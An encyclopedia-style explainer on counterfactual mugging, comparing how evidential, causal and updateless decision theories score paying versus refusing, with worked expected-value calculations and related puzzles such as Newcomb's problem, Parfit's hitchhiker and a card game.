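# Counterfactual Mugging, Evidential Choice of Policy, and the Choice of Prior

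## What is counterfactual mugging, and why does ordinary evidential decision theory refuse to pay?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Vladimir Nesov posted it as *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and it has since served as a test case for distinguishing rival theories of rational choice. The mugging is a request for money that brings the giver nothing in return. It is counterfactual because the only reason to hand over the money is that the same person would have received a much larger sum if a coin had landed the other way.

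### The case

A being that can predict people's choices tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the being asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, the being would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Do you pay?

Nesov calls the being Omega, a stock figure in puzzles of this sort; "the predictor" will do as well. In his version it asks on tails and rewards on heads. Other authors assign the two sides differently, so it is safer to speak of the asking outcome, on which the predictor requests $100, and the reward outcome, on which it may pay out $10,000. What you end up with depends on the coin and on what you are disposed to do. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the payoffs are these:

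| | Asking outcome | Reward outcome |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay on request | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| You would refuse on request | $0 | $0 |

On the asking outcome, the predictor asks everyone to pay, whether they are likely to pay or refuse. Its prediction affects your money only on the reward outcome, and evidential decision theory's verdict depends on this detail.

Nesov adds several stipulations, most of which remove some ordinary reason for paying. The predictor is completely honest and you know it, so you have no reason to doubt that there was a coin or a $10,000 prize. The deal is also unique, in that you will never meet the predictor again and whether you pay will change nothing else in the world. Without this clause the puzzle would be much easier, because paying could be an ordinary investment. According to LessWrong's reference entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, the site's founder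 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if the predictor returned repeatedly, one should pay, because paying improves one's chance of the $10,000 in the next round.

You also had no chance to prepare, because you learned of the game only after the coin had landed. Someone who knew of it beforehand could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they refused the predictor. When the request came, they would be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so they would pay. LessWrong's entry reports general agreement that anyone who can bind themselves in advance should do so. The dispute is over whether someone who made no such commitment should still pay.

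Nesov's remaining stipulation is that the coin is deterministic. This matters on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. A reader who holds that view might otherwise pay for the sake of a real counterpart in another branch who stands to collect the $10,000. A deterministic coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, so almost no branch contains such a counterpart.

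*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats a simple card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it. A second player, who can predict her behaviour almost perfectly but cannot watch her after the draw, then states an honest probability that the card is high. The higher that probability, the more Alice loses. Once she has drawn a low card, Alice does best to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, the second player will know that a hidden card is high, and her high cards will cost her a dollar. Keeping a low card hidden corresponds to handing over the $100, because she accepts a small loss on the card she drew to avoid a larger loss if she had drawn the other. According to LessWrong's entry, Garrabrant prefers this version because the original feels like an attempt to trick you, whereas in the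 card game you set up the situation yourself by trying to keep a secret.

### Expected utility, evidence and updating

Most theories of choice under uncertainty rank options by expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If utility is the number of dollars received, a fair coin toss that pays $20 or nothing has an expected utility of 10, the same as a guaranteed $10.

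The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities. The probability of S conditional on A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. With a fair die, the probability of a six conditional on an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. For each option, an EDT agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability conditional on the agent's taking that option, then adds the results. The agent picks the option with the highest total.

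*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, works through an example in which a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

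In the exam case the act helps to bring about the good result, but conditional probabilities reflect any correlation between an act and an outcome, whether or not the act causes the outcome. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates this. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off, as the payoff table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. Yet your choice is strong evidence of what the predictor predicted. If you are 95 per cent confident that it predicted correctly,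 then on Schwarz's figures taking one box has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box. Its choice is good news because it indicates that the million is already there, though it does not put the million there. In Schwarz's account, EDT amounts to choosing whatever would be good news. Causal decision theory, the main rival, counts only what an act would bring about, so an agent that follows it takes both boxes.

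In counterfactual mugging you already know how the coin landed when you choose, whereas in Newcomb's problem you choose before you have seen anything relevant. The standard way to take evidence into account is updating, or conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as giving probability zero to every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scaling up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. If you learn that a die has come up even, the probabilities of the odd numbers drop to zero, and those of two, four and six rise from 1/6 each to 1/3 each. Your prior is the distribution you started with, which here gives 1/6 to every face.

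*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions. Taking an umbrella this morning is an act, while "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy. In counterfactual mugging, only the predictor's request calls for a choice, so there are just two policies, which are the two rows of the payoff table. Soares and Fallenstein point out that EDT, as philosophers usually state it, selects the best available action given the observation rather than comparing policies, and that causal decision theory does the same.

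### The verdict once the coin has landed

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity that an EDT agent maximises as

E[U | D = d, Obs = obs],

the expected value of the utility U, conditional on the agent's making decision d and on its having observed obs. In counterfactual mugging the observation is that the coin has come down on the asking outcome. Updating on it moves the probability of the asking outcome from 1/2 to 1 and the probability of the reward outcome from 1/2 to 0.

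Suppose once more that the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time. If you pay, there is a 95 per cent chance that it expected you to, in which case you are $100 down, and a 5 per cent chance that it expected you to refuse, in which case you are also $100 down. If you refuse, you keep your money whatever it expected. So

E[U | pay, asking outcome] = 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × (−100) = −100,

E[U | refuse, asking outcome] = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.

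The agent refuses to pay. The two totals would be the same if the predictor's accuracy were 1 (it never errs) or 0.5 (it guesses) instead of 0.95.

This can look surprising, because the predictor is as accurate here as in Newcomb's problem, where its accuracy was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to an evidential agent. Your act is still correlated with the prediction, so if you pay, you learn that the predictor very probably expected you to pay. But in Newcomb's problem the prediction determines what is in a box you are about to open, whereas here it has no effect on your money when the coin lands so that you are asked to pay.

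Paying indicates that you would have received $10,000 had the coin landed the other way, but this isn't good news for an agent whose utility is the number of dollars it actually gets. The agent doesn't receive the $10,000 in any possibility that remains after the update. An agent that also cared about how it would have fared in possibilities it has ruled out could reach a different answer, but its utility function would differ from the one in the problem.

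Transparent Newcomb is a similar case in which you can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box upon seeing the money there. MacDermott and colleagues find that an EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, although the same agent takes only one when the second box is opaque. The reason is slightly different from the one in counterfactual mugging. Seeing the full box reveals the prediction, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it. When the predictor asks you for $100, you may still be quite uncertain what it predicted, but the coin has landed so that the prediction no longer affects your winnings. In both cases, once the agent has updated, its choice gives it no evidence about its winnings beyond the choice's direct effect on them.

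An agent that updates first will still refuse to pay, even if it chooses a policy instead of an act. Once it is certain of the outcome in which it is asked, the policy of paying on request is worth −$100 and the policy of refusing is worth $0, the same as the corresponding acts. The refusal therefore results from the update, whether or not refusing is a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues argue more generally that selecting a policy while still conditioning on the observation does not produce the behaviour that an agent would have wanted to commit itself to.

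An agent who follows causal decision theory also refuses to pay, because paying causes the loss of $100 and nothing else. LessWrong's entry lists "No" for both theories. Resolving the dispute over Newcomb's problem, which is about whether an act's value as evidence should count, would not settle whether to pay here.

### The value of the two dispositions before the toss

Nesov then asks the reader to look at the same situation from a moment earlier, with the coin still in the predictor's hand. The asking outcome and the reward outcome are equally likely, and each row of the payoff table has an ordinary expected value:

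disposed to pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

disposed to refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

If a thousand people who would pay and a thousand who would refuse each meet the predictor once, the payers end up with an average total of $4.95 million and the refusers with nothing. But about five hundred of the payers lose $100 each, which they could have kept by refusing when asked. In this respect the case is harder than Newcomb's problem, where a person who takes one box usually gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, no one both pays and receives the reward on the same toss. LessWrong's entry calls this a "mixed-upside" case, one in which the gains from paying go to other possible versions of the payer.

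So the two assessments conflict. Before the coin lands, an agent disposed to pay is $4,950 better off in expectation than one disposed to refuse. After the asking outcome, the agent that pays is $100 worse off than the one that refuses. The payoffs and the predictor are the same in both calculations. Only the probability of the asking outcome changes, from 1/2 to 1.

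## Why does an evidential agent that chooses policies pay?

An evidential agent will pay if it scores policies instead of acts and scores them with its prior, the probabilities it held before it learned how the coin had landed. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless EDT. The agent is still evidential because it asks how good the news would be if it turned out to follow a given policy, but it weighs that news as if the coin could still land either way.

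### The scoring rule

Let π stand for a policy, w for a possible world, P for the prior and U(w) for the agent's utility in w. A possible world is a full description of one way the game could go: how the coin lands, what the predictor predicts and what the agent does. The score of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(w | π) × U(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent adopts the policy with the highest score, looks up the action that this policy assigns to what it has observed, and takes that action. Its observation therefore tells it which part of the policy to carry out, but plays no part in the choice between policies.

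With a fair coin and a predictor that never errs, each policy is compatible with two worlds, one for each coin result, and each world has probability 1/2 given the policy. V(pay) is therefore 4,950 and V(refuse) is 0. The evidential calculation thus gives the same values that the two dispositions had before the toss. The $10,000 counts in favour of paying because the agent's policy is evidence about the prediction. The policy is no evidence about the coin, so the reward outcome has the same probability given either policy.

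The agent need not doubt what it sees. Suppose a bystander offers it an even bet on the coin just after the predictor asks for money. The best policy is to bet on the outcome that leads the predictor to ask, because the bystander makes the offer only when the coin has landed that way. Soares and Fallenstein remark that conditioning on what one has observed is usually the best policy. They add that an agent that chooses policies can always behave like one that updates, but the reverse is not always true.

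### Why the agent needs both changes

Acts or policies, and updated probabilities or the prior, give four possible procedures. With a perfect predictor and a fair coin, they score the two options as follows:

| | Updated on the request | Scored under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts** | pay −$100, refuse $0: the agent refuses | pay −$100, refuse $0: the agent refuses |
| **Policies** | pay −$100, refuse $0: the agent refuses | pay $4,950, refuse $0: the agent pays |

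Like the agents in the updated column, an agent that goes back to the prior but still scores acts refuses to pay, because it hands over $100 only in worlds where the predictor has asked for it. Conditioning on paying therefore raises the probability of the asking outcome from 1/2 to 1, just as updating on the request would. Refusing a request is also possible only on the asking outcome, so refusing scores $0, compared with a loss of $100 for paying.

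Describing the second act more loosely makes matters worse. Suppose the agent compares "I hand over $100" with "I hand over nothing", and thinks it equally likely that it is a payer or a refuser. Two types of agent and two coin results make four equally probable cases. The agent hands over nothing in three of them, including the one in which a payer collects $10,000. Handing over nothing therefore has an expected utility of 10,000/3, or about $3,333, all of which comes from a prize that only payers win.

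MacDermott and colleagues state that to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, an agent must both select its decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations. They illustrate this with Transparent Newcomb, where the need to stop conditioning is plain but the need to select a rule is harder to see. If the predictor is perfect, anyone who takes both boxes finds the second box empty and gets $1,000. Someone who takes only the second box gets the million, unless they are the odd sort of person who does so only when that box is empty. So under the prior, even the act of taking one box is good news, provided that the agent does not think it overwhelmingly likely to be that odd sort of person. The same reasoning does not work in counterfactual mugging, because a payer who wins the reward never actually pays.

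### A predictor that makes mistakes

The rule applies just as well to a biased coin and a fallible predictor. Let p be the prior probability of the reward outcome. Let a be the probability that the predictor expects payment given that the agent's policy is to pay, and b the probability that it expects payment given that the policy is to refuse. A payer loses $100 on the asking outcome whatever the prediction was, and either type of agent collects $10,000 on the reward outcome if the predictor expected it to pay. So

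V(pay) = p × a × 10,000 − (1 − p) × 100,

V(refuse) = p × b × 10,000.

Subtracting one from the other, paying has the higher score when

p(a − b) × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 100.

With a fair coin, p and 1 − p cancel, which leaves a − b > 0.01. If the predictor is right about 95 per cent of payers and 95 per cent of refusers, then a is 0.95 and b is 0.05. Paying then has an expected value of $4,700, and refusing has an expected value of $250, which comes entirely from the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor is equally accurate for payers and refusers, paying has the higher expected value when that accuracy exceeds 50.5 per cent.

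With a perfect predictor, a − b is 1 and the condition becomes 10,000p > 100(1 − p), so p must be above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. Between these two cases, the less probable the reward outcome is, the better the predictor has to be:

| Prior probability of the reward outcome | a − b must be above |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 1/4 | 0.03 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 |
| 1/20 | 0.19 |
| 1/50 | 0.49 |
| 1/101 | 1, which no predictor can exceed |

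Here p is simply given, although people disagree about which of an agent's past or possible distributions should supply it.

Whether the agent should pay depends on the gap between a and b, and a predictor can have a good record without any gap. Suppose 99 people in 100 would pay, and a predictor expects everyone to. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but a and b are both 1, so with a fair coin the expected value of refusing is $50 higher than that of paying. Now suppose a predictor expects payment from 3 per cent of payers and 1 per cent of refusers. It is wrong about nearly every payer, but the gap is 0.02, and the expected value is $100 for paying and $50 for refusing.

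Newcomb's problem has a similar threshold. Here a is the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing given that the agent takes one box, and b is the probability given that it takes both. One-boxing wins when (a − b) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, that is, when a − b exceeds 0.001. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulated version with $1 in the transparent box, in which a learning program chose its probability of taking one box and the predictor read that probability. One-boxing was the best policy when the predictor's accuracy exceeded 0.55, which corresponds to a − b = 0.1. The program consistently settled on the better policy both above and below that threshold.

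In the simulation, the chance of a favourable prediction rose linearly with the program's chance of one-boxing. With such a predictor, an agent in counterfactual mugging gains nothing by randomising. If it pays with probability r, its score is (1 − r)V(refuse) + rV(pay), so the best policy is either always to pay or never to pay, unless the two values are equal, in which case every r does equally well.

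Both a and b are the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) complains that decision theorists rarely separate an agent's model from the facts, and adds a term for the agent's model to the formula for evidential expected utility. An agent that mistook a charlatan who guesses by flipping a coin for a good predictor would pay, and its choice would be correct according to its own model.

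A harder problem is that a can be undefined. It is a probability conditional on the agent's having a policy of paying, and an agent that is certain it will refuse gives that policy probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein raise this difficulty for evidential reasoning about acts, and warn that it may recur in reasoning about policies. Giving the policy a small positive probability does not necessarily help. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays struck it. Conditional on taking the better action, it concludes that it has been damaged.

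Something similar could happen in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent is nearly sure that it is a refuser, and believes that only a fault arising after the prediction could turn it into a payer. Then, even given that the agent has the policy of paying, the predictor most likely expected it to refuse. So a and b are both close to 0, paying scores about −$50, and the agent refuses, even if the predictor is excellent at predicting agents without such a fault. The $4,950 therefore depends on a prior in which payers are mostly agents that the predictor would have recognised as payers. Readers naturally assume such a prior, but the scoring rule doesn't guarantee it.

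### Formal versions in the literature

Simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) is a toy theory designed for puzzles like this one. Its user lists the possible worlds and their prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent might have to act, and the actions available in each. The user then assigns an outcome to every combination of world and policy, and a utility to every outcome. The agent follows the policy with the highest average utility under the prior.

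For counterfactual mugging, the list contains two worlds (one for each coin result), a single situation (the predictor's request) and two policies. In SUDT, the probabilities of the worlds do not vary with the policy. The assignment of outcomes accounts for the prediction by giving the agent $10,000 in the reward world if its policy is to pay and nothing if its policy is to refuse. To allow for mistaken predictions, one can split the worlds further by how the predictor would respond to each policy. SUDT then gives the same scores as above. It does not settle whether the prediction is an effect of the policy or merely correlated with it, since the assignment of outcomes is the same in both cases.

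SUDT also handles a variant in which updating makes the favourable outcome very improbable but not impossible. A million people with the same aims sit in separate rooms, and the predictor tosses a coin with a one in a thousand chance of landing on its rare side. The predictor asks everyone which side came up if it was the rare side, but asks only one randomly chosen person if it was the common side. The group wins if everyone who is asked answers correctly.

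Someone who hears the question and updates should put the odds on the rare side at about 1,000 to 1, because being picked alone was a one-in-a-million chance. If everyone answers "rare" for this reason, the group wins one time in a thousand, whereas a policy of answering "common" wins 999 times in a thousand. Each person who updates has the right probabilities for their own situation, but the group loses almost every time when they act on them. Choosing policies under the prior can therefore matter even when the agent has not ruled out the worlds where its policy does well.

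SUDT needs a complete list of situations. *Embedded Agency* raises this concern about updateless decision theory in general, which it says only makes sense if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. This requirement is easy to meet in counterfactual mugging, which has one possible request and two possible replies.

The word "policy" in the name of a theory does not mean that the theory is updateless. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend EDT to agents that alternate between acting and observing, and find two natural ways to do it. Write h for the history of actions and observations so far. Their action-evidential agent predicts its next observation using

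P(next observation | h, next action),

and their policy-evidential agent uses

P(next observation | h, next action, policy for all later steps).

The two kinds of agent differ in an example where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notices at the outset that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and sees less reason to visit the doctor. The action-evidential agent does not draw this conclusion until it meets the kitten, so it prefers to go to the doctor.

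However, both agents condition on h, so they update on everything they have seen. Everitt and his co-authors confirm this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both agents avoid looking, because each would take both boxes once it knew what was inside. In counterfactual mugging, h includes the predictor's request, and only one decision remains. The two theories agree when there is a single decision, so both agents refuse to pay.

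Starting the calculation before the toss would not change this. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be time consistent, meaning that its action after every possible history must be the best available, as judged from that history. A policy of paying fails this test once the predictor has asked for the money. Updateless EDT drops the requirement and evaluates the whole policy once, under the prior.

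MacDermott and colleagues supply the formal version that matches the rule used here. They draw a decision problem as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and give each ordinary variable an extra parent called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its decision rule, which in a problem with one decision is simply its policy. Where ordinary EDT conditions utility on the decision and the observation, updateless EDT maximises

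E[U | decision rule = π],

with no observation after the bar.

In a graph of counterfactual mugging, two paths would link the decision rule to the agent's winnings. One runs through the act and carries the $100 cost when the agent is asked to pay. The other runs through the prediction and carries the $10,000 when the agent is rewarded instead. Both paths matter if the agent conditions only on the rule, but the second becomes irrelevant once it observes the request. For Transparent Newcomb with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that agents that take both boxes can expect $11,000, while an agent committed to taking one box when it sees the million can expect $990,010.

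They also argue that a prediction should depend on the agent's rule and never directly on its decision. Otherwise, an agent that saw the prediction first could adopt the rule of doing the opposite, and no predictor could be accurate. Counterfactual mugging gives a simpler reason for the same view. On the reward outcome, the agent never receives a request and so makes no decision about one, which means the predictor can only be predicting what the agent's policy would have it do if asked.

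### Where a causal agent agrees

A causal agent can also choose policies under the prior. It asks how probable each world would be if something intervened to give the agent a certain policy, whereas an evidential agent asks how probable each world is given that it has that policy. The causal agent's choice in counterfactual mugging depends on whether the intervention can affect the prediction.

If the agent chooses its policy before the predictor reads it, choosing to pay makes the predictor more likely to predict payment. The quantities a and b measure that effect, and the causal agent pays under the same conditions as the evidential agent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the corresponding point about Transparent Newcomb. An agent that commits to one-boxing before the predictor reads its source code does well by both evidential and causal standards,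 because the commitment is both evidence of a full box and a cause of one. MacDermott and colleagues likewise find that updateless CDT takes one box in that problem.

Now suppose that the predictor has already made its prediction when the causal agent chooses its policy. Let k be the probability that the predictor expected payment. Nothing the agent does now can alter k, so a and b both give way to it:

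causal score of paying = p × k × 10,000 − (1 − p) × 100,

causal score of refusing = p × k × 10,000.

With a fair coin, refusing is better by $50 for any k. This causal agent therefore refuses, even though it chooses between policies and uses the prior. An evidential agent in the same position pays because its policy is still evidence of the earlier prediction. The result fits a proposition that Everitt and colleagues prove about their causal agent. Intervening on all of its future actions gives it the same probabilities for its next observation as intervening on only the next one, because later interventions don't affect earlier events.

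Some causal theorists place the agent's policy further back in time. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a causal theory in which the agent evaluates interventions on its policy, which causes both its act and the prediction. For Barnett, choosing to take one box in Newcomb's problem includes choosing to have been the kind of agent that does so. An agent that reasons this way, using the prior, would pay in counterfactual mugging even if it first considered the problem long after the prediction. However, the agent must treat its present deliberation as control over a disposition it already had when the predictor examined it, and many causal theorists would deny that it has such control.

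Soares and Fallenstein take the stricter view of what a causal agent can affect. In their example, a researcher can release a virus that will cost a wealthy artificial agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The virus would also hurt the researcher, who releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. A causal agent that chooses policies adopts the policy of refusing, and the researcher does not release the virus. But if the researcher bases the prediction on a copy of the agent's source code obtained earlier, what the agent does now cannot causally affect the copy's behavior. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the causal agent will then pay, even though it is choosing a policy.

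The same split appears in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no predictor. Two agents running identical code must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless EDT cooperates, because an agent's own policy is evidence of its twin's, while updateless CDT defects, because neither policy causes the other.

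Barnett thinks that evidential agents give too much weight to such correlations. His example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. A policy of smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an evidential agent that chooses policies abstains, even though abstaining doesn't improve its health. MacDermott and colleagues reply that philosophers doubt whether the case is well defined, and that updateless EDT is probably adequate in practice.

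This objection does not change the evidential agent's verdict in the usual version of counterfactual mugging, where the predictor examines the agent's policy. It would apply if the predictor looked only at a gene that is more common among payers. Suppose 60 per cent of payers and 40 per cent of refusers have the gene, and the predictor expects payment from everyone who has it. The gap between a and b is then 0.2, so the evidential agent pays if the coin is fair. A causal agent refuses even if it chooses its policy before the predictor looks, because choosing to pay would not give it the gene.

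## What reason is there to pay once the coin has landed against you?

The $4,950 in favour of paying is an average over both results of the toss. By the time the predictor asks for money, the agent knows how the coin landed and that paying will leave it $100 poorer. Anyone who recommends paying has to explain why the average should still matter to the agent.

### The case for refusing

An agent can understand the problem and still refuse to pay. It can agree that payers do better on average, and that before the toss it would have preferred to be one. But that average includes a $10,000 prize that the predictor will never hand over. If the agent pays, it loses $100 and nobody it believes exists gains anything, because the only beneficiary would be the agent itself in a situation that did not happen.

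*"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), a blog post, quotes the writer Scott Alexander's report that most people who hear the problem aren't tempted to pay, even though his version asks for only $5 and offers $1,000,000 if the coin lands the other way. According to LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov pointed out that the slogan "rationalists should win", which people more often use against two-boxers, could be read as advice to refuse. The agent already knows that it is not in the outcome where payers win.

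An agent can refuse to pay here without having to act on its latest information in every case. Abram Demski contrasts mixed-upside cases like this one, where ignoring an observation benefits only the agent's counterfactual selves, with "all-upside" cases, where it benefits the agent itself.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who is a near-perfect predictor will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 once you get there. Once you reach the cash machine, you are already safe, so paying looks like a pure loss. An agent that reasons this way would refuse to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave it in the desert. An agent that pays despite already being safe loses $1,000 and lives. The second agent does better, and you can see this from what actually happens to each of them, without averaging over outcomes that didn't happen.

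Counterfactual mugging fails that test. Among the people whom the predictor asks for money, those who refuse are all $100 better off than those who pay. To show that payers do better, you have to include the case where the coin lands the other way, and the weight of that case depends on the prior. A theory can therefore recommend paying the driver and refusing the predictor without contradicting itself. It would be harder to find a natural theory that recommends refusing the driver and paying the predictor.

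### Letting the policy decide

The most direct argument for paying is that an agent should carry out the best policy, which here includes paying. Alexander's version is that if making a decision is like deciding what kind of person you are, or how you are programmed, then you should decide to be someone who pays, and therefore pay. The argument doesn't require a second meeting with the predictor, because the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 in a single game.

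A refuser will object that the argument is circular, because paying is the best policy only if the reward outcome still counts, which is the point in dispute. Defenders of paying can answer that the refuser's calculation is circular too, since it assumes that only the remaining outcome matters. They can add that people do decision theory ahead of time to guide later choices, when both results of the toss are still open. Without the reward outcome, the problem would just be a stranger asking for $100.

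This answer seems right as advice for someone who has not yet met the predictor. It is less clear why the advice should bind someone who never accepted it and now knows how the coin landed.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* accepts that paying in cases like this is not rational in the ordinary sense. It places the reason for paying outside decision theory, closer to loyalty to one's past self. If someone has resolved to act as they would have wanted to commit to acting beforehand, they pay because refusing would betray that resolution. But a person who first hears of the game after the toss may never have made such a resolution.

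Some academic theories come close to this view. The essay mentions Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", on which it is rational to follow through on a plan even when doing so has become harmful, and Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, on which you should do what you would have bound yourself to do. Meacham's rule applies even to people who made no plan, because it depends on what they would have chosen. The essay's author doubts that it is enough to evaluate dispositions instead of acts, as David Gauthier did. Once you have learned that a deterministic coin landed on the side that means you are asked to pay, a disposition to pay only loses you money. So the theory must also require you to set that knowledge aside.

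A case of Will MacAskill's, retold in the essay, shows how demanding this can be. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover your home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in the left-hand box if he expected you to choose the right, and nothing in it if he expected you to choose the left. You can see the bomb. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box even when you see a bomb there carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box almost guarantees the cleaning. Unless death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, the best policy is to take the left-hand box even though you can see the bomb.

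The essay accepts this result, but many philosophers take such cases as a refutation. Schwarz criticises functional decision theory, a theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that gives similar advice, for its "insane recommendations" in blackmail cases, Transparent Newcomb and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor example here, since an ordinary evidential agent also cooperates with its twin. The bomb case is closer to counterfactual mugging, because in both the agent can see that it is in the outcome where the policy does badly. In counterfactual mugging, $100 may be too small a sum for people to feel the difficulty.

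### Caring about the self who would have won

An agent might instead pay because it cares what happens to its counterfactual self. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, treats this as a separate reason to act as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. It requires no earlier commitment, so it applies even to an evidential agent meeting the problem for the first time. It gives an orthodox causal agent no reason to pay, because paying when the coin lands one way has no effect on what happens when it lands the other way.

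The concern need not be very strong. Suppose the agent values a dollar in its counterfactual self's pocket at w times a dollar in its own. With a perfect predictor, it pays if

w × 10,000 > 100,

so w has to exceed only 0.01. With a fallible predictor, the condition is w(a − b) > 0.01, where a and b are again the probabilities that the predictor expected payment from a payer and from a refuser. An agent with w = 1 makes the same choice as an updateless EDT agent facing a fair coin. Stastny remarks that having preferences about counterfactual worlds is one way to describe what being updateless means.

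This argument also holds if the offer is unique, but it gives an agent that lacks the concern no reason to pay. The usual statement of the problem measures utility in dollars the agent actually receives, so w is 0. Such an agent isn't inconsistent, and it isn't short-sighted either, because it has no later benefit to overlook. Nesov made the coin deterministic to block the reply that the other outcome is real somewhere.

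Alexander connects this kind of concern with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. He imagines a poor man telling a rich man that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor man says he had resolved that, if he were the rich one, he would give the other man charity if he predicted that the other man would do the same for him. People who would pay the predictor might give to the poor man too. Alexander admits that this skips some complications, such as whether the poor man can really predict anyone. Charity is also easier to defend than paying the predictor, because the poor man exists and the gift will help him, whereas the $100 in counterfactual mugging helps nobody.

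### Repeated play

Yudkowsky's appeal to repeated play concerns a different problem, in which the predictor makes such offers regularly and paying looks sensible to most people. Suppose that an agent that pays now will also pay next time, that one that refuses now will refuse again, and that the predictor will know this. If the chance of another round is q, paying costs $100 today and adds $4,950 × q in expectation, so it is worthwhile when q exceeds roughly 2 per cent. An agent can reach this conclusion after updating on today's toss, and so can a causal agent if paying now affects how the predictor treats it later.

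When the offer is unique, q is 0 and the argument gives no reason to pay. Defenders of the argument could say that no real agent meets a problem completely fresh, because an agent's habits come from many similar situations. That may help explain why some people feel they ought to pay. But Nesov stipulated that paying will change nothing else in the world, which rules out any benefit from keeping up a good habit.

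### The card game

In Garrabrant's card game, Alice must decide whether to show a low card, and hiding it corresponds to paying the predictor. High and low cards are equally likely. When the second player, Bob, states a probability p that her card is high, Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. This scoring rule makes honesty his best strategy. If he believes that the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

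(1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)²,

which is lowest when p = q.

Showing a low card costs Alice nothing. If she hides it and Bob knows she always hides her cards, p is 1/2 and she loses 25 cents.

But if she is someone who shows low cards, her high cards cost her $1 each, whether she hides them or not. *Embedded Agency* gives the two expected losses:

show low cards: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents,

hide every card: 0.5 × $0.25 + 0.5 × $0.25 = 25 cents.

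Hiding the low card costs her 25 cents, and it would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high. So the return on paying is 3 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 in counterfactual mugging.

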